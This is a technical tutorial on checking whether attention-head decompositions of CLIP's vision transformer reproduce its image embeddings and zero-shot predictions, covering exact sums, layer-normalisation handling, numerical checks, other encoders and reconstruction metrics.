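# Testing whether attention-head decompositions of CLIP reproduce its embeddings and predictions

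## What CLIP computes and what a faithful decomposition would have to show

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a family of neural networks that turn images and texts into vectors in one shared space. In that space, a photograph of a dog is closer to the sentence "a photo of a dog" than to a sentence about a bridge. OpenAI published the first models in 2021, and other groups have since trained open versions on other data. People use CLIP to classify and search images, and as a component of larger systems that segment or generate them.

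CLIP computes an image's vector by adding up contributions from each part of the network. Some of these contributions seem to concern a particular subject, such as colour, written letters or geographical location. Interpretability researchers have used this to describe CLIP part by part. One can test such a description by rebuilding the vector from the parts it names and comparing the result with the original. A match would prove different things depending on what the description claims.

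### Two encoders and a shared space

A CLIP model consists of an image encoder and a text encoder. Each ends in a linear projection, a multiplication by a matrix, which carries its result into the shared space. The vector at the end is the embedding of the image or the text. CLIP compares an image $I$ with a text $t$ by the cosine of the angle between their embeddings:

$$\mathrm{sim}(I,t)=\frac{\langle M_{\text{image}}(I),\,M_{\text{text}}(t)\rangle}{\lVert M_{\text{image}}(I)\rVert\;\lVert M_{\text{text}}(t)\rVert}$$

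The formula divides by both lengths, so only the directions of the two vectors count.

Radford, Kim and colleagues trained the two encoders together on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). In each training step, the encoders embed a batch of $N$ pairs (32,768 in their case), and the procedure compares every image with every text. It then adjusts the weights to raise the similarity of the $N$ true pairs and lower that of the $N^2-N$ false ones, which is why CLIP's name includes "contrastive". The model learns only from which text came with which image, without a list of object classes.

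CLIP can classify images without further training, which is why the method is called zero-shot. To sort photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard benchmark, one puts each class name into a template such as "An image of a {class}" and embeds the resulting sentences. The predicted class is the one whose sentence embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the photograph's embedding. As Radford and colleagues point out, this amounts to a linear classifier whose weights are the text embeddings. Their best model reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet without using any of the 1.28 million labelled training images. The template "A photo of a {label}." raised accuracy by 1.3 points over the bare class name, and averaging 80 templates added another 3.5. Because CLIP's accuracy depends on the prompts as well as the model, a test of a decomposition has to hold the prompts fixed while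 it changes the image embedding.

CLIP is also convenient to decompose because its classifier is linear. The length of a photograph's embedding is the same for every class, so the ranking of the classes depends only on the embedding's inner products with the normalised text embeddings. Inner products distribute over sums, so if the image embedding is a sum of several hundred vectors, each class score is, up to a common factor, a sum of several hundred smaller scores. We can then ask how much a single part of the network contributed to a photograph's score for "Chihuahua".

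### Inside the image encoder

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, the kind of image encoder that most of the decomposition work examines. It cuts the image into square patches, turns each patch into a vector and adds information about the patch's position. It then adds another vector, the class token, to this sequence. The class token starts out the same for every image and picks up information as it passes through the network. The encoder's final output is computed from the class token alone.

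In between lies a stack of layers with two blocks each. The attention block contains several attention heads that work in parallel. To update the class token, a head computes a weight for every position in the sequence, with weights that sum to one, forms the weighted average of what it reads at those positions, and adds the result to the class token after multiplying it by a matrix of its own. The MLP (multilayer perceptron), a block of neurons that processes each position separately, then adds another vector. Neither block overwrites what was there before. If $Z^{l}$ holds the vectors at all positions after layer $l$, and MSA stands for the attention block (multi-head self-attention), then, leaving out normalisation steps,

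$$\hat Z^{l}=Z^{l-1}+\mathrm{MSA}^{l}(Z^{l-1}),\qquad Z^{l}=\hat Z^{l}+\mathrm{MLP}^{l}(\hat Z^{l}).$$

The running total is called the residual stream. After the last layer, CLIP normalises the class token and projects it into the shared space. ViT-L/14, the most common model in this literature, divides an image into 256 patches, each 14 pixels wide. It has 24 layers of 16 heads, or 384 heads in all. Its residual stream has 1,024 dimensions and its embedding has 768.

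A head in such a network affects the final embedding in two ways. Its direct contribution is the vector it adds to the residual stream, which the projection maps into the embedding at the end. Its indirect effect is the change that vector causes in the outputs of later layers, which take the stream as input. A decomposition of the final embedding records only direct contributions. An early MLP may contribute almost nothing directly and still be indispensable, because later heads depend on its output.

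### Three claims that share the name of faithfulness

Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, expanded the additions above to write CLIP's image embedding as a sum of direct contributions from the heads, the MLPs and the initial class token. Later work uses the same sum, including *From Weights to Concepts* (2026), which attaches human-readable concepts to the weights of each head. Researchers who call such a decomposition faithful may mean any of three things.

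The weakest requirement is that the components add up to the embedding. This holds for any weights, because every block adds to the stream and the last step is linear once the normalisation is accounted for. Even an untrained network with random weights passes this check, so it can reveal a mistake in the code but not how CLIP recognises a dog.

The claim that some of the components are enough is much stronger. Gandelsman and colleagues make it for the attention heads in the last four layers, but nothing in the architecture guarantees it. Another model with the same equations could spread its direct contributions evenly over all layers, or rely on its MLPs. Testing the claim requires replacing the other components with something neutral and measuring how far the embedding and the predictions move on real images. The need for this test is easy to overlook when the equation is exact. *Enhancing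 Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), for example, writes the embedding as a sum over layers, heads and image positions, plus a residual term $\epsilon$ that contains the initial class token and the MLP outputs and makes the equation exact. Explaining the embedding by the heads alone assumes that $\epsilon$ does not matter, and the risk in that assumption differs from model to model. Even a favourable result would concern only direct contributions, so it would not mean that CLIP could run without its MLPs.

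The third claim is that a simpler version of a head's contribution can replace the original, a vector of 768 numbers that is hard to interpret directly. With TextSpan, an algorithm that picks text descriptions whose embeddings capture most of the variation in a head's output, the simpler version is the part of the vector that lies in the span of those embeddings. This claim also needs an experiment, because a handful of texts may not cover what the head varies over.

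Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it reflects how the model actually reaches its prediction, and plausible if people find it convincing. When an explanation can itself make predictions, researchers often measure its fidelity, the degree to which it reproduces the original model's decisions. Fidelity can be measured this way for a rebuilt CLIP embedding. But inferring the same reasoning from the same decisions requires assuming that two models that always agree also work alike. Failure to reproduce CLIP's predictions is therefore clearer evidence against a decomposition than success is for it. This assumption is less of a problem here than for an explanation that comes from a separate model, because the vectors in the sum are CLIP's own, but it is still a problem because the sum leaves out how the network arrived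 at them.

Jacovi and Goldberg also argue against verdicts of "faithful" or "not faithful". An approximation loses information, so it will always deviate from the model on some inputs. They prefer to ask how faithful an explanation is for a given model, task and set of inputs. This approach suits CLIP because a reconstruction may do well on ImageNet and badly on satellite photographs.

### Why a good reconstruction does not vouch for the labels

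None of the three claims supports the labels given to heads, such as "letters" or "places". The exact sum contains no labels, and neither does a test that keeps or removes whole heads. The stand-in test does use texts, but only as directions. The reconstruction depends on the subspace that the chosen texts span, so any other set of directions with the same span would give the identical embedding, whatever sentences went with it. A person or a language model assigns a label such as "geolocation" after reading the list of texts, and the computation doesn't use it.

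Some heads' lists of descriptions are much easier to label than others. In ViT-L/14, the top five descriptions for one head in layer 22 are photographs with the letters V, F, D, T and X. For a head in layer 21, they include Italian pizzerias, a motorsport race, urban street fashion and an animal trainer. Gandelsman and colleagues acknowledge that many heads lack a clear role. They suggest that the head may have no coherent property, the pool of candidate texts may lack the right description, or the role may appear only when several heads are considered together. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (2025), which studies a different type of CLIP encoder, adds that CLIP learns many more concepts than it has heads, so each head has to encode several. If so, even a coherent list could describe only part of what a head encodes.

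In *Pruning the Paradox*, Madasu, Lal and Howard (2025) tried to measure how well each head's texts fit together. They had ChatGPT name the concept behind each head's five leading texts and asked three other language models how many of the five fitted the name. ChatGPT named the head with the pizzerias "Professions", and at most one of its texts fitted. One author checked 100 of the judgements by hand and mostly agreed with them. The score measures whether five sentences belong together, which in Jacovi and Goldberg's terms is plausibility. Madasu and colleagues also switched heads off and measured the effect on accuracy. On the CIFAR-100 image benchmark, the accuracy of OpenAI's ViT-B/16 fell from 68.2% to 51.7% without its most consistent heads, but only to 65.4% without its least consistent ones. The pattern held in most of their comparisons. One exception was a ViT-B/16 trained on the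 open LAION data, which lost more accuracy on the simpler CIFAR-10 when the inconsistent heads were removed. So heads with coherent texts tend to matter for accuracy, though possibly for reasons other than the concept ChatGPT named.

Better evidence for a head's label comes from using it to predict the effect of an intervention. Gandelsman and colleagues did this on Waterbirds, a dataset that pastes water birds and land birds onto backgrounds of water or land. Models tend to rely on the background and so misclassify water birds on land. The researchers replaced the direct contributions of all the heads they had labelled as location heads with their averages over a set of images, a step known as mean ablation. In ViT-L/14, accuracy on the combination of bird and background with the lowest accuracy rose from 47.7% to 72.9%. Removing ten random heads instead raised it to 57.7% in the best of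 five trials, so some of the gain does not depend on choosing location heads, but a large part of it does. In the larger ViT-H/14, accuracy rose less, from 37.2% to 43.3%, and random removal left it at 37.0%.

### What rides on the answer

People would like to use head labels to find and remove the part of a model that carries an unwanted cue, and Waterbirds is a simplified case of this. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) suppresses heads that respond to written words, so that CLIP still classifies a cat as a cat when the word "Goose" is written across it. This kind of removal is safe only if the decomposition describes what the model does. Removing the labelled heads' direct contributions leaves part of the cue in place if the cue also reaches the embedding indirectly, and it removes other information too if a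 head does more than its label describes.

In *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder*, Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues (2026) used the same decomposition, with TextSpan as a cross-check, to look for heads in ViT-L/14 that carry gender and age cues. They measured bias by Cramér's V, which is zero when the predictions for a profession do not depend on the group and grows as they diverge. Mean-ablating four gender heads lowered it from 0.381 to 0.362, while ablating random heads from the same layers left it at 0.381 on average. This comparison somewhat favours the chosen heads, because the researchers had tuned their selection thresholds on the same bias measure. The share of female doctors whom the model classified correctly rose from 13.4% to 29.6%, but accuracy on nurses fell by 5.4 points. Removing the three candidate heads for age barely changed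 the bias (0.224 to 0.222). Yasser and colleagues conclude that ablation is a diagnostic tool and should not be used to debias a model.

The claims also determine the order of the tests. The exact sum comes first, because an error there would make every later result unreliable. The experimenter then chooses how to measure the distance between two embeddings and between two sets of predictions, and what to substitute for a removed component. The next tests go from coarse to fine, starting with the late attention heads as a group, then text descriptions in place of head outputs, and then neurons and single directions within a head. The experimenter can apply the same procedure to the text encoder, which is also a transformer. Interpreting a reconstruction that recovers only part of the original score comes last and requires the most judgment.

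## Write the image embedding as an exact sum and check it

Every reconstruction test replaces some terms of a sum and keeps the others, so a missing or misplaced term distorts all later results. The equations in Gandelsman et al. omit the attention layers' biases and leave layer normalisation to an appendix, but code must include both to match a real model.

### From the residual stream to one vector per head

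An image cut into $N$ patches enters the encoder as a matrix $Z^0$ with $N+1$ columns, one for the class token (position 0) and one for each patch. Each column has $d$ entries, the width of the residual stream. With $\hat Z^l$ again standing for the stream between the attention block and the MLP of layer $l$, substituting each layer's equations into the next, up to the last layer $L$, gives

$$Z^{L}=Z^{0}+\sum_{l=1}^{L}\mathrm{MSA}^{l}(Z^{l-1})+\sum_{l=1}^{L}\mathrm{MLP}^{l}(\hat Z^{l}).$$

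CLIP reads its embedding from the class token's column, written $[\cdot]_{\text{cls}}$. Leaving the final normalisation aside for now, the embedding is this column multiplied by the projection $P$, a $d'\times d$ matrix, where $d'$ is the dimension of the shared space. Multiplication by a matrix distributes over a sum, so

$$M_{\text{image}}(I)=P[Z^{0}]_{\text{cls}}+\sum_{l=1}^{L}P[\mathrm{MSA}^{l}(Z^{l-1})]_{\text{cls}}+\sum_{l=1}^{L}P[\mathrm{MLP}^{l}(\hat Z^{l})]_{\text{cls}}.$$

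For ViT-L/14, the sum has 49 terms: the initial class token, 24 attention blocks and 24 MLPs. The network's nonlinear steps, such as the softmax that produces the attention weights, are inside the terms. The sum is exact for each image, but computing the terms requires running the model on that image.

The attention terms split further. An attention block concatenates the outputs of its $H$ heads and multiplies the result by an output matrix. As the appendix of *From Weights to Concepts* spells out, one gets the same result by cutting the output matrix into $H$ blocks, multiplying each head's output by its own block and adding up. Each head's output is in turn a weighted sum over positions. With the biases included,

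$$[\mathrm{MSA}^{l}(Z^{l-1})]_{\text{cls}}=b_O^{l}+\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{i=0}^{N}x_i^{l,h},\qquad x_i^{l,h}=\alpha_i^{l,h}\left(W_{VO}^{l,h}\,\mathrm{LN}^{l}(z_i^{l-1})+W_O^{l,h}b_V^{l,h}\right).$$

Here $z_i^{l-1}$ is the column of the stream at position $i$, and $\mathrm{LN}^l$ is the normalisation that the layer applies to its input. Head $h$ attends from the class token to position $i$ with weight $\alpha_i^{l,h}$. The head's value matrix, with bias $b_V^{l,h}$, is applied to the normalised stream, and the head's block of the output matrix, $W_O^{l,h}$, maps the result back to the stream. The product of these two matrices is $W_{VO}^{l,h}$. The output bias $b_O^l$ belongs to the whole layer, not to any one head. Because the attention weights sum to one over the positions, the value bias adds the same vector $W_O^{l,h}b_V^{l,h}$ to the head's output on every image.

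Projecting each piece gives $c_{i,l,h}=Px_i^{l,h}$, a vector in the shared space. ViT-L/14 has 98,688 of these per image (24 layers, 16 heads and 257 positions). Summing over positions leaves one vector per head:

$$c_{\text{head}}^{l,h}=\sum_{i=0}^{N}c_{i,l,h}.$$

The 384 head vectors, the 24 MLP terms and the initial token make 409 components, plus the biases.

Summing over layers and heads instead gives one vector per position, $c_{\text{token}}^{i}$, which Gandelsman and colleagues use to draw heatmaps. They write the embedding as the sum of these vectors alone, but this leaves out the MLPs and the initial token, so the equation is approximate and would fail a numerical check. An exact sum has to include the initial token (position 0), although it matters little for classification. When they replaced its contributions in ViT-L/14 with their averages, ImageNet accuracy fell only from 75.25%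 to 74.38%.

The index $i$ refers to a position in the input of layer $l$. By the late layers, the column at a patch's position already contains information from other patches, so $c_{i,l,h}$ measures what the head read at that position, which may have come from elsewhere in the image. Gandelsman and colleagues number layers from 1 in their equations but from 0 in their head labels, so the last four of the 24 layers are labeled 20 to 23. Yasser and colleagues number layers from 0 in their equations as well.

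### The final layer normalisation

Before projecting the class token, CLIP applies layer normalisation, which shifts and rescales a vector according to the mean and standard deviation of its own entries. Writing $x=[Z^L]_{\text{cls}}$ for the class token after the last layer,

$$\mathrm{LN}(x)=\gamma\odot\frac{x-\mu\mathbf 1}{s}+\beta,\qquad s=\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}.$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the $d$ entries of $x$, $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero, and $\mathbf 1$ is the vector of ones. The vectors $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. This step isn't linear because $\sigma$ depends on all the components together.

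The normalisations at the input of each block cause no such difficulty, because the sum uses only the blocks' outputs. For the final normalisation, Gandelsman and colleagues record $\mu$ and $\sigma$ while the model runs on the image, then treat them as constants. They absorb the scale $\gamma/s$ into $P$ and split the remaining term, $P\beta-\mu P\gamma/s$, which is a constant vector for the image, equally among all the $c_{i,l,h}$. Each head of ViT-L/14 thus receives 1/384 of this vector, and the MLPs and the initial token receive none of it.

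Researchers studying language models commonly freeze the standard deviation. The appendix of *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) notes that this makes the normalisation linear without changing the computed result. That is true as long as the experimenter only adds up the original components, because the real model would compute new statistics if one were replaced.

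The mean does not need freezing. It is a linear function of the vector, so the mean of a sum is the sum of the means, and each component can carry its own. *From Weights to Concepts* uses the same fact in geometric form: subtracting the mean projects a vector onto the space orthogonal to $\mathbf 1$. If $x_k$ runs over everything that the network adds to the class token (the initial token, heads, MLPs and attention output biases), then

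$$M_{\text{image}}(I)=\frac1s\sum_k u_k+P\beta,\qquad u_k=P\bigl(\gamma\odot(x_k-\mu(x_k)\mathbf 1)\bigr).$$

This version assigns the mean exactly and keeps the learned bias $P\beta$ as a separate term. The two versions have the same total. For a single head, the original vector minus the exact one is

$$\left(\mu(x_k)-\frac{\mu}{LH}\right)\frac{P\gamma}{s}+\frac{P\beta}{LH}.$$

The disagreement is confined to two fixed directions of the shared space, $P\gamma$ and $P\beta$.

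The equal split cannot affect any result that uses the whole sum. It also cancels when two heads are compared on the same image, because both include the same share, and it leaves the order of the positions in a heatmap unchanged. It does affect the length of a head's vector, the head's inner product with a text, and any comparison between heads and MLPs. Zeroing heads also removes part of the learned bias. Mean ablation leaves the share of $P\beta$ in place, since that share is the same on every image. But the share of $\mu P\gamma/s$ varies, so mean-ablating a head removes some variation that came from other components. Similarly, mean-ablating all the MLPs leaves in place the heads' share of the correction for the MLPs' own means. These effects may well be small, but the exact assignment avoids them with almost no extra work.

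### Recomputing the statistics after a replacement

Suppose an experimenter replaces some components in the stream, so that the standard deviation term changes from $s$ to $s'$. With the means assigned exactly, let $M_{\text{frozen}}$ be the reconstruction that keeps $s$ and $M_{\text{new}}$ the one that uses $s'$. The two satisfy

$$M_{\text{new}}-P\beta=\frac{s}{s'}\left(M_{\text{frozen}}-P\beta\right).$$

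The standard deviation is one number per image, so recomputing it scales all the components by the same factor but leaves the bias fixed. If $P\beta$ were zero, neither cosine similarity nor the predicted class would change. With a bias, the prediction can change only if the components and the bias shift the score difference between two classes in opposite directions. For example, suppose the components put "cat" 0.030 above "dog" and the bias puts "dog" 0.020 above "cat", so "cat" wins by 0.010. If $s'$ is 1.6 times $s$, the components' 0.030 shrinks to about 0.019 and "dog" wins.

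Keeping the old mean adds the vector $(\mu'-\mu)P\gamma/s$ to the reconstruction, where $\mu'$ is the mean after the replacement. Rescaling cannot remove this error.

In language models, the choice between frozen and recomputed statistics can matter a great deal. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) removed layer normalisation from every GPT-2 model with only a small loss in performance (0.03 in cross-entropy for the largest). In the resulting models, a component's direct contribution to the output scores equals its exact direct effect. A forum post with the same title reports that, in the original GPT-2 Small, the usual estimate of an attention head's direct effect is off by about 50% on average, because it reuses the cached statistics after removing the head.

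That figure does not apply directly to CLIP. Removing one head from GPT-2 changes the scale of everything else in the stream, and a small change in a large total can be as large as the head's own contribution. GPT-2's probabilities depend on that scale, but CLIP's cosine similarity depends on it only through the balance with $P\beta$, so the error should be much smaller in tests that use cosine similarity or predicted classes. Computing both versions would check this, and it requires no further run of the model once the uncentred vectors $x_k$ are stored. If the two disagree, the version with recomputed statistics is the one that corresponds to changing the class token in the actual network.

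### The numerical check

Before replacing anything, one adds up all the components and biases and compares the total with the unmodified model's embedding of the same image. The cosine between them should be 1 up to rounding. Cosine misses errors in length, but the relative error, which is the length of the difference divided by the length of the model's embedding, catches errors in both length and direction. It should be around one part in a hundred thousand or less in 32-bit arithmetic, and can be a hundred times larger in 16-bit arithmetic. Repeating the calculation at higher precision distinguishes rounding errors from mistakes such as a missing term, because only the rounding errors shrink.

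You can often identify the cause of the error from its pattern. The table assumes a vision transformer that takes its embedding from the class token, except in the row on pooling.

| Mistake | What the difference looks like | Does cosine reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| An attention bias ($b_O$ or $b_V$) is missing | Same direction on every image, with a length proportional to $1/s$ | Yes, if the bias is large enough |
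| The final bias $P\beta$ is missing | The same vector on every image | Yes, if the bias is large enough |
| The initial token comes from before the extra normalisation that CLIP applies ahead of layer 1 | Same direction on every image, with a length proportional to $1/s$ | Usually |
| The standard deviation divides by $d-1$ instead of $d$ | The components are about 0.05% too short when $d=1{,}024$ | Hardly |
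| The reference embedding has been scaled to length 1 | The two vectors differ only in length | No |
| The code reads the class token, but the model pools its output in another way | Large, and different on every image | Yes |

When the total is wrong, comparing intermediate results locates the fault. The head contributions in one layer plus $b_O^l$ should sum to the output of that attention block, and all the unprojected terms should sum to the class token before the final normalisation. The check should use trained weights, because many implementations initialise biases to zero and code that omits them can pass on an untrained network.

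The sum can be correct even when individual components are wrong. Swapping the labels of two heads leaves it unchanged, and so does moving a constant from one component to another. To test a single head, one can run its attention block with the output bias and every other head's block of the output matrix set to zero. The result at the class token should equal that head's unprojected vector. Checking the sum also can't detect a model that was loaded incorrectly, because it compares the model with itself. For example, OpenAI's CLIP weights require a particular activation function in the MLPs, and with a different one the sum would still match the degraded embedding. To catch such errors, one can check that the model reproduces its known zero-shot accuracy, which is 75.25% on ImageNet for the ViT-L/14 that Gandelsman and colleagues used.

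### RepDecompose and other vision transformers

The derivation above relies on a single class token and plain attention over all positions. Other vision transformers restrict attention to windows, merge neighbouring patches between layers or average all positions at the end, and each variant would need its own derivation. *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi, 2024) automates these derivations with an algorithm called RepDecompose.

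RepDecompose works backwards from the final embedding through the computation graph, the record of operations kept during a forward pass. At an addition, it follows both inputs and collects the terms from each. At a linear operation such as a matrix multiplication, it decomposes the input and applies the operation to every term. It keeps the summands separate when an operation sums over heads or positions, and it treats the concatenation of heads as a sum of vectors padded with zeros. It stops at a nonlinear operation and returns the value there as one term. In an MLP, it passes back through the last matrix and stops at the activation function.

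Unless stopped, the procedure would continue through the heads into earlier layers and return a rapidly growing number of paths. Balasubramanian and colleagues cut the graph at the input of every head and MLP, leaving only direct contributions. They freeze the statistics of the final normalisation, as Gandelsman and colleagues do, but divide the mean among all the terms, including the MLPs. The two implementations can therefore give different vectors for the same head even though both pass the numerical check.

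Balasubramanian and colleagues applied the method to CLIP, DeiT, DINO, DINOv2, Swin and MaxViT. For DeiT, they kept 65 late components separate and combined everything else into one additional vector, so the sum is exact even though it doesn't list every term. MaxViT also contains convolutional blocks, which they did not decompose.

The sum for a model such as DeiT is exact in that model's own embedding space, which has no matching text encoder. To compare the components with texts, Balasubramanian and colleagues trained a linear map for each component so that the mapped vectors together approximate CLIP's embedding of the same image. For DeiT, the average cosine distance (one minus the cosine) from CLIP's embedding was 0.17, compared with 0.23 when all components shared a single map. A test of text descriptions on DeiT would therefore include an approximation error that the decomposition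 of CLIP itself doesn't have.

### Why CLIP-ResNet decomposes only at the end

Some CLIP models use a ResNet, a convolutional network, as their image encoder. A ResNet also adds each block's output to a running total, but it then applies a ReLU (rectified linear unit), which sets negative numbers to zero. The ReLU of a sum does not always equal the sum of the ReLUs, so there is no unique way to divide the result between the blocks. For example, if one block contributes 3 and another −2, the ReLU of their total is 1, but the ReLUs of the two numbers add up to 3.

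*Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* therefore begins after the last ReLU. At that point the network holds a vector $z_i$ for each of $K$ image positions, with one entry per neuron. CLIP-ResNet puts the average of these vectors in front as a class token, adds a learned position vector to every entry in the sequence and applies one attention layer, whose output at the class token is the embedding. Leaving out biases, as the paper does,

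$$M_{\text{image}}(I)=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{i=0}^{K}a_i^{h}\,z_iW_{VO}^{h},$$

where $a_i^h$ is the attention weight of pooling head $h$ on position $i$, and $z_i$ is a row vector that already includes the position vector. Each neuron multiplies its own row of $W_{VO}^h$, so the sum splits further into pairs of a neuron and a head.

The same numerical check applies, with the pooling layer's biases restored. But the sum describes only that layer, which has 48 heads in RN50x16, whereas ViT-L/14 has 24 layers of heads. The convolutional layers affect the sum only through the final neuron values.

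### SigLIP and other encoders without a class token

SigLIP is a widely used family of encoders that resembles CLIP but is trained with a sigmoid loss, which is computed separately for each image–text pair. As of October 2026, no head-level decomposition of its image embedding appears to have been published. Recent work on these encoders uses other methods. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), for instance, examines the SigLIP encoder inside the language model Gemma 3 with attention rollout, which combines attention maps from several layers to estimate where information came from. This produces a map of image regions rather than vectors that add up to the embedding.

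SigLIP-2's pooling step is an obstacle because code written for CLIP would try to read a class token, and SigLIP-2 has none. Instead, as *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) describes, a learned query vector attends to all the patches after the last layer, and this pooling layer produces the embedding.

An exact sum should still be possible for SigLIP by freezing the pooling layer's attention weights, passing each earlier head's output through the layer at every patch position, and counting the layer's own MLP as a separate component. Layer normalisation would be harder to handle than in CLIP because SigLIP normalises each patch before pooling, which gives one standard deviation per patch instead of one per image. Recomputing these standard deviations after a replacement would change the relative weights of the patches, and the attention weights and the pooling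 MLP's output would change too. Frozen and recomputed reconstructions could then differ in direction even without a bias.

A simpler way to study the effect of the sigmoid loss alone is to use a model from *The Explainability Illusion* (2026). *The Explainability Illusion* trained a SigLIP model with a class token, which a different family of explanation methods required, by training OpenCLIP's ViT-B/32 on LAION-400M with only the loss changed. The model reaches 57.45% zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet. It has the architecture of an ordinary CLIP vision transformer, so the sum and the check apply to it without modification.

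## Choose the measures: cosine similarity, explained variance, accuracy and agreement

Once the sum passes its numerical check, an experimenter can start replacing parts of it and measuring how much each replacement changes the embedding and the predictions. The usual measures can give very different results. A reconstruction with a cosine similarity of 0.9 to the original may have lost more than a third of what distinguishes one image from another, and one that matches CLIP's accuracy may still give different answers to most queries.

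To put both embeddings of image $i$ on the same scale, divide the original and the reconstruction by the length of the original, and call the results $z_i$ and $\hat z_i$. Let $\bar z$ be the mean of the $z_i$ over the dataset, $w_k$ the text embedding of class $k$ scaled to length 1, and $y_i$ the correct class. CLIP predicts the class $c_i$ with the largest $\langle z_i,w_k\rangle$, and the reconstruction predicts $\hat c_i$ in the same way. A softmax with temperature $\tau$ turns the cosines into class probabilities:

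$$p_{ik}=\frac{\exp(\cos(z_i,w_k)/\tau)}{\sum_j\exp(\cos(z_i,w_j)/\tau)}.$$

The last column of the table gives the score of a reconstruction that ignores the image and always returns $\bar z$.

| Measure | Formula, averaged over images where it has an index $i$ | Score of $\bar z$ |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine | $\langle z_i,\hat z_i\rangle/\lVert\hat z_i\rVert$ | Often high |
| Centred cosine | $\cos(z_i-\bar z,\;\hat z_i-\bar z)$ | Undefined, counted as 0 |
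| Explained variance | $1-\sum_i\lVert z_i-\hat z_i\rVert^2\,/\,\sum_i\lVert z_i-\bar z\rVert^2$ | 0 |
| Zero-shot accuracy | 1 if $\hat c_i=y_i$, otherwise 0 | The share of one class (0.1% on ImageNet) |
| Agreement | 1 if $\hat c_i=c_i$, otherwise 0 | The share of images that CLIP puts in one class |
| Divergence | $\sum_k p_{ik}\log(p_{ik}/\hat p_{ik})$ | Above 0, with no fixed value |

Only accuracy needs correct labels. Agreement and divergence need a set of class texts, and the other three need nothing but images.

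Much of the evidence on how these measures diverge comes from methods that break up CLIP's final embedding into words or learned directions, without identifying which heads produced them. These methods also need a way to judge an approximate embedding, and several were evaluated with more than one measure.

### Why raw cosine flatters a reconstruction

CLIP's image embeddings do not spread evenly in all directions. They share a large common component, so any two of them have a positive cosine on average. Call this average $r$. The squared length of the mean is the average inner product over all pairs, so $\lVert\bar z\rVert^2=r$ (up to a term that vanishes in a large dataset). The average cosine between the mean and the individual embeddings is then

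$$\frac1n\sum_i\frac{\langle z_i,\bar z\rangle}{\lVert\bar z\rVert}=\frac{\lVert\bar z\rVert^2}{\lVert\bar z\rVert}=\sqrt r.$$

With $r=0.5$, the mean reaches an average cosine of 0.71 while carrying no information about any image. No other constant vector does better.

The same component inflates the score of reconstructions that do carry information. Suppose a reconstruction keeps the mean and recovers a share $V$ of the squared length of an image's deviation from it. For an image whose deviation has typical length and is perpendicular to the mean, and whose recovered part is a projection of that deviation, the raw cosine is $\sqrt{r+(1-r)V}$ and the centred cosine is $\sqrt V$. At $r=0.5$ this gives:

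| Share of the deviation recovered | Raw cosine | Centred cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.71 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

A raw cosine of 0.9 corresponds to $V=0.62$.

How large is $r$ for CLIP? Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings*, plot the pairwise cosines of six encoders as histograms without giving the averages, but another of their measurements constrains them. It concerns the modality gap, the tendency of CLIP's image and text embeddings to occupy separate regions of the shared space. On ImageNet, the distance between the mean image embedding and the mean text embedding is 0.86 for both ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/14. If $r_I$ and $r_T$ are the average pairwise cosines among images and among texts, and $q$ is the average cosine between an image and a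 text over all pairs, then

$$r_I+r_T=0.86^2+2q\approx0.74+2q.$$

As long as $q$ is not negative, $r_I$ and $r_T$ average at least 0.37, so a constant vector reaches a cosine of at least 0.61 on the images, the texts, or both. We can't tell from the formula how the total divides between $r_I$ and $r_T$. Each $r$ also depends on the dataset, and a collection of bird photographs will have a larger $r$ than a sample of the web. Measuring $r$ takes very little computation, since it is the squared length of the average unit embedding.

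Concept decompositions can also contain the mean. In *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) factorise a matrix of image embeddings by singular value decomposition, which finds the directions that account for most of the data, and then rotate these directions so that each image loads strongly on only a few. They noticed that the first direction often captured the mean, with nearly the same loading on every image, and they dropped it from their statistical test for structure. Their reconstruction algorithm does not drop it, and they judge the reconstructions by raw cosine. This cosine rises with the number of concepts, as expected, but part of it comes from the mean, which is the same for every image.

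Centring, which subtracts the mean of the original embeddings from both vectors, removes this advantage. Subtracting each set's own mean instead would hide a constant error in the reconstruction. Centred cosine still ignores how far each embedding lies from the mean. A reconstruction that shrinks every deviation from the mean to a tenth of its size scores a perfect 1, although its embeddings are almost identical to each other.

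### Explained variance depends on how one computes it

Explained variance does depend on length. Using the mean embedding as the reconstruction for every image scores exactly 0, and a worse reconstruction scores below 0. The sensitivity to length can mislead, because CLIP's predictions don't depend on an embedding's overall length. If $\hat z_i=z_i/2$ for every image and $r=0.5$, explained variance falls to 0.5 while every prediction stays the same.

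The formula in the table pools the errors of all images before dividing. Dhimoïla and colleagues compute one ratio per embedding and average the ratios, which gives more weight to embeddings close to the mean, where the denominator is small. Their results also show why the denominator is worth checking. For all six encoders, their explained variance equals 1 minus the mean squared error to within 0.002. That would follow if the average squared distance from the mean were 1, but for vectors of length 1 it is $1-\lVert\bar z\rVert^2$. Either the embeddings had a different scale or the calculation did not subtract the mean, in which case reproducing the common component raises the explained variance.

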